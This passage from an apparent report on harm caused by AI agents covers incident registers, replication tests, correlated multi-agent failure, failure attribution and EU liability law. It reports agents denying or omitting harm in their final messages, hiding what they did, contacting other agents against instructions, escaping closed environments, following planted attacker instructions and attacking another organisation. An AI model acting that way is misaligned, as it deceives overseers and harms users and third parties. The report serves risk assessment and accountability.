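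Differences in reporting also make the register weak evidence that autonomy raises the risk of harm, although it may well do so. Among the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved realised harm. The share was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But most records of assistants are reported weaknesses, while many records of fully autonomous agents are real events. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full register the same mix of reporting routes, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% respectively. These adjusted figures are shaky too, because some of the cells behind them contain only one or two records.

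In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compiled a larger collection of failures between people and agents. They started from 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agent products, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the source reports and kept 695. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist.

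The 695 cases are better evidence of the forms that failure takes than of how often it occurs, because the researchers excluded 52 candidates in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. They sorted the cases into 12 types, and every type occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked alone for long stretches.

Wang and colleagues, whose ROGUE-AI project recreated the Replit deletion, have a narrower list of 199 incidents in which an action chosen by a language-model agent caused harm or served an attacker. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases), followed by disclosure and escapes from a closed environment (10 each). Agents usually acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or had authority that nobody checked (21).

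The list contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from 2026 up to October, and the number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. More agents, worse agents or more attentive journalists could each explain the rise, and we can't separate these causes using the list.

### What the counts leave out

The most important missing number is how often agents work without incident. The rate of harm would be about 1 in 54,000 if the 184 harmful records in the first register came from 10 million tasks, and about 1 in 54 million if they came from 10 billion. No public source shows which total is closer.

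The registers also miss losses that nobody reported. One might try to estimate these from the overlap between two lists, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one repository and 16 in the other, with 6 in both. The usual formula gives:

20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

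The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so the estimate of 53 suggests that about 23 are missing from both. The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is false here, because both repositories rely heavily on news reports, and an incident that no journalist heard about is unlikely to be on either. The estimate is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

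The search for the 695 incidents also missed some. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all.

Companies cannot rely on their agents to report losses either, as the database study showed. In the ROGUE-AI tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

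Registers provide little information about severity, because each event usually gets one record regardless of its size. An attack by hundreds of agents counts the same as one agent's wrong deletion. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources included a figure. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also had no information on whether a safeguard had worked.

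It is often unclear whether an incident involved more than one agent. ROGUE-AI's list puts 8 of its 199 incidents (about 4%) in a multi-agent setting. This could be an undercount, because the list assigns each incident only one setting, so a deletion by a coding agent appears under coding even if another agent sent it the wrong path. Journalists may also not know that a second agent was involved. The figure is still reasonable evidence that most publicly reported harm does not need a group of agents.

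### What tests can add

Tests can supply one of the numbers that registers lack, the chance that an agent errs when it meets a hazard. ROGUE-AI measures this by comparing the two versions of each rebuilt task, as with the Replit deletion:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The harm rates of 18% to 33% given earlier for the five models come from the sessions with a hazard. In sessions without one, the rates were at most 1%, so the hazard accounts for nearly all of the harm.

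These rates belong in the third position of the frequency formula. Reading "18%" as the chance that an agent will cause harm on an ordinary working day would greatly overstate that chance, because the researchers put a hazard in each of those sessions. An assessor still has to find out how often the hazard occurs in the organisation's own work.

The project reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%), but only 57 (53%) were with its five main models. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in another 23, and 16 more replications succeeded in later rounds, some after the researchers had changed the set-up, for example by giving the agent more turns. The 89% is good evidence that the reports describe mistakes that some model can make, but the 53% is the better guide to models in use in 2026. A failed replication does not rule out the hazard, because the true rate of harm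 could still be as high as about 20% after 15 sessions without harm.

Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. Testing an agent on the organisation's own files and permissions should therefore reveal more about the risk of harm than comparing models' published safety scores. The rebuilt situations are uncertain too, because when another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed for only 6 of them on whether the harm recurred.

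Published safety scores are also hard to use because different benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, can rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues compared 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the resulting rankings was no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 4% and 6% of harmful requests on one benchmark, among the lowest rates of the models tested. On another, which hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads, both followed those instructions every time. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate on the first benchmark, 74%, and the lowest on the second, 40%.

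Some disagreement between the benchmarks is natural, because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills. One of the four benchmarks barely distinguished between models, since nearly all of them scored zero on it. The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, but it is a strong reason not to treat any single score as a measure of general safety. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

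Many tests omit the most common kind of real harm, which occurs without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong folder by mistake. Only two of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed weight failures by severity, so most count an unnecessary notification the same as a large payment to the wrong account.

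### Why single-agent results do not add up

Suppose that in tests, each of ten agents makes a certain error on 2% of days. This result doesn't determine the chance that at least one agent errs on a given day. That chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, if the errors are independent, 2% if the agents always err together, and 20% if no two ever err on the same day.

The effect of errors coinciding depends on how many agents must err to cause harm. If one error is enough, as when any agent can delete a shared database, harm is less likely when errors coincide, because they fall on fewer days. If harm occurs only when every agent errs, as when ten agents check the same invoice, harm is most likely when errors always coincide. If each agent errs 2% of the time, the chance of harm is then 2%, compared with practically zero for independent errors.

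Even this range assumes that an agent errs as often in a group as alone, and there is evidence that it does not. Li and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on a coding benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group under a central coordinator. Groups can also do better than single agents on some measures, as with the final answers in the AgentLeak tests. A formula that uses only the single-agent rate could not have predicted both results.

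All nine multi-agent benchmarks in the comparison run in closed simulations with restricted tools, and none tests whether errors spread through a system in commercial use. In one of them, a compromised agent got others to take harmful actions between 3% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and how the agents were arranged. That range is too wide to apply to an untested system.

### The rare large loss

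The last step, asking whether failures happen together, is easiest to see with round numbers. A company runs 1,000 agents. On any day, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that costs $10,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many days, is:

1,000 × 1/10,000 × $10,000 = $1,000 a day

The company's agents might make errors independently, or they might all share a flaw, such as a faulty update that makes them misread one rare date format. In the second case, they all make the error on the day a date in that format appears. The expected loss is $1,000 a day in both cases.

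| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Days without any error | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| Days with two or more errors | about 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Loss on the worst plausible day | $20,000 to $40,000 | $10 million |
| Typical loss in a year | about $365,000 | nothing |
| Chance of a $10 million day within a year | practically zero | about 3.6% |

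The company with independent errors will usually lose between $250,000 and $490,000 a year and can budget for that. The company with the shared flaw loses nothing in about 96 years out of 100 and $10 million in most of the others. Its chance of at least one such loss over ten years is about 31%. For a firm that can't survive losing $10 million, the shared flaw is the greater risk, even though the average losses are the same.

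The dangerous company also has the better safety record, so after a quiet year its managers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that their agents are more reliable than a competitor's.

Testing more agents at once adds little evidence about flaws they share. To be 95% confident that an error is rarer than 1 in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If each agent-day counts as a trial and errors are independent, 1,000 agents can complete these trials in a month. But if the agents share a flaw that depends on the date, all 1,000 agents on one day amount to a single trial, and 30,000 days is about 82 years. The company would have to look for the flaw directly, for example by giving the agents unusual dates.

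Real systems lie between the two versions. Suppose a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent. The expected loss stays at $1,000 a day, and most years look like those of the first company, but each year there is about a 0.4% chance that all 1,000 agents fail at once. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor and estimate it for equipment such as backup pumps. No good estimates exist for groups of language-model agents. Models tend to choose the same wrong answers, as described earlier, which suggests that the shared fraction is well above zero.

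A spending limit for the whole group helps far more when the agents share a flaw than when their errors are independent. Suppose the company blocks all payments once the day's errors reach $50,000. When errors are independent, the limit almost never takes effect, because that requires five errors in one day. With the shared flaw, it reduces the loss on the $10 million day to $50,000 and the expected loss from $1,000 to $5 a day, if the block works instantly and the company can recognise errors as they occur. In practice, a limit on total payments is easier to enforce than a limit on errors, but it would have to be high enough for normal business. Updating a few agents at a time also limits the damage, but only if the flaw becomes apparent before the update reaches the rest.

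### How serious the harm is now

People who have examined the evidence disagree about whether multi-agent harm is already a serious problem. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found limited evidence about it from deployed systems. Firms told the Gradient Institute that they seldom build agents to coordinate with one another. The eight multi-agent incidents on ROGUE-AI's list are consistent with this, as are the best-documented deletions, each of which involved a single agent.

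The case for taking these harms more seriously rests mainly on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. A sceptic can reply that this was an unusual test, because OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations is also limited evidence, because it shows that agents can harm outsiders but not that interaction between agents caused the harm.

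But the Hugging Face case weakens the firms' reassurance. OpenAI had not designed its agents to coordinate either, and other firms may also have agents that can reach the same message channels.

Wang and colleagues tested how little prompting agents need to start using such a channel. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish without a decryption key, which had supposedly gone to another agent. A configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had told them to use. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 asked for it on the board, the first about a minute after the run began. When the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead of the board, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

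In another run, the instructions forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original reports, and the added pressure may explain part of the result. No agent ever passed on a key, because none of the agents that held one opened the board. The experiment is good evidence that agents will try to make contact without permission, but it is not evidence that these attempts usually lead to harm.

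The multi-agent incidents on the list were also easier to replicate than most. Seven of the nine multi-agent replications showed a statistically clear effect of the hazard, compared with 32 of all 108 replications. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the cases from events that had already gone wrong. Still, the results suggest that the small number of reported cases may reflect how few such systems exist more than how safe they are.

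#### What the experts expect

Expert forecasts are more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in three rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 categories of risk, including multi-agent risks, was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations carry on as they are, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the categories. Assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, it was at least 5% for all 24.

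The panel answered between September and November 2025, so its estimates are not a reaction to the incidents of the following summer. They also can't be evidence of harm that has already happened. Their size deserves caution for several reasons:

- The experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, and people who specialise in a risk may be the most worried about it.
- The researchers acknowledge that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting.
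- The figures are averages, and a few high answers can produce a high average. If one expert in ten says 50% and the others say 0.1%, the average is about 5%.
- Catastrophe covered non-financial outcomes, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, that are hard to compare with a sum of money.

One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. If that is right, adding the multi-agent estimate to the one for cyberattacks would count some of the same disasters twice. The survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists consider catastrophe a real possibility, but the percentages are too uncertain to use in calculating expected loss.

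The sceptics have better evidence about frequency, since most harm on record needed only one agent, usually one with access it should not have had. The other side has the stronger argument about severity, because the Hugging Face attack grew as large as it did through messages between agents, and because a flaw shared by many copies can stay hidden for years. An organisation with three different agents and a person who reads their work should probably put most of its effort into permissions and backups. One that runs hundreds of copies with the same credentials can learn little about its worst case from the public counts. It would do better to ask which single fault could reach all the copies, and how much they could spend, delete or disclose before somebody stopped them.

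## Finding the cause and the responsible party

After a loss, the principal wants to know what to change and the victim wants to know who will pay. Answering these questions takes an investigation in four stages: preserving the records, rebuilding the sequence of events across the agents, looking for a step that determined the outcome, and linking each agent to its principal.

### The order of an investigation

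Agents that keep running change the evidence, because they summarise their own histories, overwrite shared files and may restart on an updated model. Once staff have stopped any continuing harm, they should copy the logs, messages, shared files, instructions, permissions and model version before they repair anything. They should store the copy where no agent can write to it, because agents sometimes tamper with evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to hide what they had done.

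Rebuilding the sequence of events is harder with several agents because each may keep its own log and clock. Suppose the stock agent logs sending a report at 09:00:05, and the buying agent logs receiving it at 09:00:02. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so the clocks differ by at least three seconds, and investigators have to correct for that before they compare other entries.

A log that records only actions is not enough. An entry such as "ordered 1,200 units" does not show whether the buying agent misread a correct figure or accepted a wrong one. These records settle most such questions:

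| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A number linking each message to the one that prompted it | The order of events, even if clocks disagree |
| What each agent had read when it acted | Whether it made the error or accepted it |
| Model version and instructions | Whether a rerun would test the same agent |
| A separate credential for each agent | Which agent acted |
| The person who authorised the task, and any limits | Who the principal is, and whether the agent exceeded its authority |

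Inside one company, a list of agents and their owners is enough to link each agent to a principal. Between companies, a name in a message does not prove who sent it, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in but could not tell who. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports.

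A language-model agent's training can also cause its behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, with permission to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company that buys access to a model has its own transcripts but usually no access to the training data, so it can investigate what the model did but usually not whether training caused it.

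### Can a model find the decisive step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do the third stage. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

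The corrected run keeps everything before step t and adjusts what follows. If several mistakes meet the condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program had generated 126 of the systems. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and other tools. Three experts read the logs and named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each failure. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. In the first round, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the experts settled these by discussion.

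GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it identified a mistake, or repeatedly split the log and chose the half it identified as containing the mistake. The table averages the published results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
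|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracy for naming the agent, 53.5%, and the best for naming the step, 14.2%, came from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than guessing at naming the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy for the step. Using the first method to choose the agent and the second to search only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

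Two other results are more encouraging. The method that reads the whole log at once picked a step within five of the right one in 43% of the hand-built system's failures. In those cases, a person would have eleven steps to check instead of a hundred. Across all of that system's failures, the agent that each method identified most often as responsible was also the one the experts identified most often. The methods are therefore useful to an engineer deciding which agent to improve, but not to anyone deciding who caused a particular loss.

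#### Later work

*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, the researchers planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know the cause without relying on anyone's reading of the log. The drawback is that each failure has a single cause, while real failures may have several.

Methods have improved too. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a small model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures to identify the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy so far on both parts of Zhang and colleagues' data, but every method it compared was still much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Part of that gap comes from how accuracy is measured. *A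 Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Investigators can check whether a suspected step caused a failure by correcting it and running the task again on a test copy. They need to do this several times because a language model may act differently on each run. If 17 of 20 reruns fail with the mistake left in and only 2 of 20 fail with it corrected, the mistake raised the chance of failure from about 10% to about 85%. That is strong evidence that the mistake contributed to the failure, but it also means that a mistake can be more or less "decisive".

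### Where investigations fail

*Records are missing.* An agent may have kept no log, or staff may have deleted it when they shut the agent down. A log can also be useless if messages between agents drift into forms that people cannot read, as Reid and colleagues warn may happen. Partial records are misleading because, if one company logged everything and another logged nothing, only the first company's mistakes are visible.

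Sometimes the records are complete but no step is clearly decisive. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of the runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the requirement for a single answer. It combines several people's judgements about which steps led to the failure, and grades the reasons a model gives.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by adopting the convention of choosing the earliest mistake. In the stock-order example, this would identify the stock agent but not the buying agent, which could have stopped the order by checking. The convention is sensible for deciding where to start repairs, but coming first does not make a mistake more blameworthy.

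*Many reasonable actions produce the harm together.* The five agents that shared a lake of 100 units each took 11 a round and emptied it in the fourth round. If one of them had taken 10, the group would have taken 54 a round and the lake would still have run out in the fourth round. No single agent's restraint would have prevented the loss, so the test for a decisive mistake does not identify one. An investigator then has to examine the shared environment and ask who could have set a common limit and whether anyone could see the total.

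### Sharing a loss

Suppose that different firms supplied the stock agent and the buying agent, and that the £8,640 excess order required both the stock agent's wrong report and the buying agent's missing check. Lawyers and philosophers often ask whether the loss would have happened without a party's mistake. Here, avoiding either mistake would have prevented the loss, so each firm is responsible for all of it under this test, and the shares add up to twice the loss.

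The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation, can also divide a loss into shares that always add up to the total. One starts from a situation in which nobody makes a mistake, introduces the mistakes one at a time, and records how much each adds to the loss. A party's share is the average amount its mistake adds across every possible order.

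| Order | Stock agent's mistake adds | Buying agent's mistake adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent first | £0 | £8,640 |
| Buying agent first | £8,640 | £0 |
| Average | £4,320 | £4,320 |

After the refund and the return journey, the company's actual loss on the order was £2,460, so each firm's share would be £1,230.

The shares need not be equal. If the buying agent would have over-ordered by £1,000 even with a correct report, its mistake adds £1,000 when counted first and £8,640 when counted second, so its share is the average, £4,820. The stock agent's share falls to £3,820.

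The method also handles a case that the simple test gets wrong. Suppose two stock agents from different suppliers had each sent the same wrong figure, and either report would have been enough to trigger the order. Removing one report changes nothing, so under the simple test neither supplier is responsible and the whole loss falls on the buying agent. The three mistakes can be added in six possible sequences. The buying agent's mistake is the one that brings about the loss in four of them, and each stock agent's in one, so the shares are £5,760 for the buying agent and £1,440 for each stock agent.

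These figures depend on who counts as a party. If all three mistakes had been necessary, each share would be £2,880, and a firm that had split its work between two agents would owe £5,760, even though it might have made only one mistake with a single agent. It is therefore better to count principals than agents. The calculation also needs a loss estimate for every combination of mistakes, which means 4 estimates for two parties, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty.

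Nor does an equal contribution to the loss settle who should pay:

- *Duty.* If the contract said that the buying agent could rely on the stock figures, its supplier broke no promise by leaving out a check.
- *Foresight.* A supplier that had seen tenfold errors before had more reason to guard against them than one that had not.
- *Ability to pay.* If one supplier is bankrupt, the calculation does not show whether the victim or the other supplier should bear its £4,320.

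### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) partly addresses how people harmed by defective products can establish the cause and who is responsible. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products.

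Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software now counts as a product. According to the explanatory recitals in the full text of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals also count the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer too, which could include one that builds its own warehouse agents. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

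Several provisions suit agents that interact. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Another party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For example, a victim owed £100,000 could recover all of it from the maker of a robot, which could then seek a share from the maker of its faulty navigation software. If one manufacturer cannot pay, the other bears the loss instead of the victim.

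Under these rules, a court also presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. Manufacturers can contest all of these presumptions.

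The presumptions help least when many reasonable actions combine to produce the harm. They make a defect easier to prove, but a manufacturer can rebut them by showing that its agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect. In the lake example, all five manufacturers might succeed.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which differ in timing and content. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed theirs. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as software and service providers. This could matter a great deal when the decisive log comes from another company's agent, although a third party's refusal does not create a presumption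 of defect. Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the United Kingdom, treating software and AI as products is still only a proposal. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

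The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a separate law with a different purpose. Its definition of a serious incident covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

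The definition determines what providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The word "indirectly" allows for a chain of agents. For example, one agent's wrong report could lead a robot to block an exit, and somebody could die in a fire as a result. But the definition refers to "an AI system", whereas the OECD's definition of an incident expressly includes events that arise between systems. The harms it lists do not include purely financial losses, however large.

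### Moffatt v. Air Canada

People can be compensated for purely financial losses under ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

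Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

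Records also mattered in this case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

The decision is a clear example of a principal answering for its software, but it offers limited guidance on groups of agents. A small-claims ruling does not bind higher courts. The chatbot only gave information, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a principal is bound by an order its agent places by mistake. Only one company was involved, and the victim was a consumer. A business whose buying agent relied on another firm's selling agent might find it harder to show that the reliance was reasonable.

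### Losses that fall outside

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The last column gives the more likely route for other claims.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Other possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Negligence |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | Contract, negligence |
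| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes, if the loss has a cost | Contract |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used for work | No, even if the person also used it privately | Contract |
| Disclosure of personal data | No | Data protection law |
| Discrimination | No | Equality law |
| Purely financial loss | No | Contract, negligence |
| Outage of a service | Only if it leads to covered damage | Contract |

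Purely financial loss is money lost without any injury or any damage to property or data. If a warehouse robot breaks a visitor's arm, the visitor's lost wages are covered because they follow from the injury, but the same sum wasted by a booking agent on the wrong flight is not covered. Excluding purely financial loss would leave out drivers who overpay because pricing programs keep petrol expensive, and customers of a shop whose agent directs payments to the wrong account.

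The rules have a similar gap for data. A person can claim the cost of recovering family photographs that an agent deleted, but not if a free backup exists, because then there is no material loss. PocketOS, the booking company whose database an agent deleted, would have had no claim under these rules, because it is a company and used the data for business.

Companies can fill much of the gap by contract, for example by agreeing who pays if one firm's agent relies on a wrong figure from another's. These contracts do not help outsiders, such as the customer who waited an extra week because the buying agent had emptied the supplier's stock. That customer could complain to the supplier but had no contract with the company whose agents caused the shortage.
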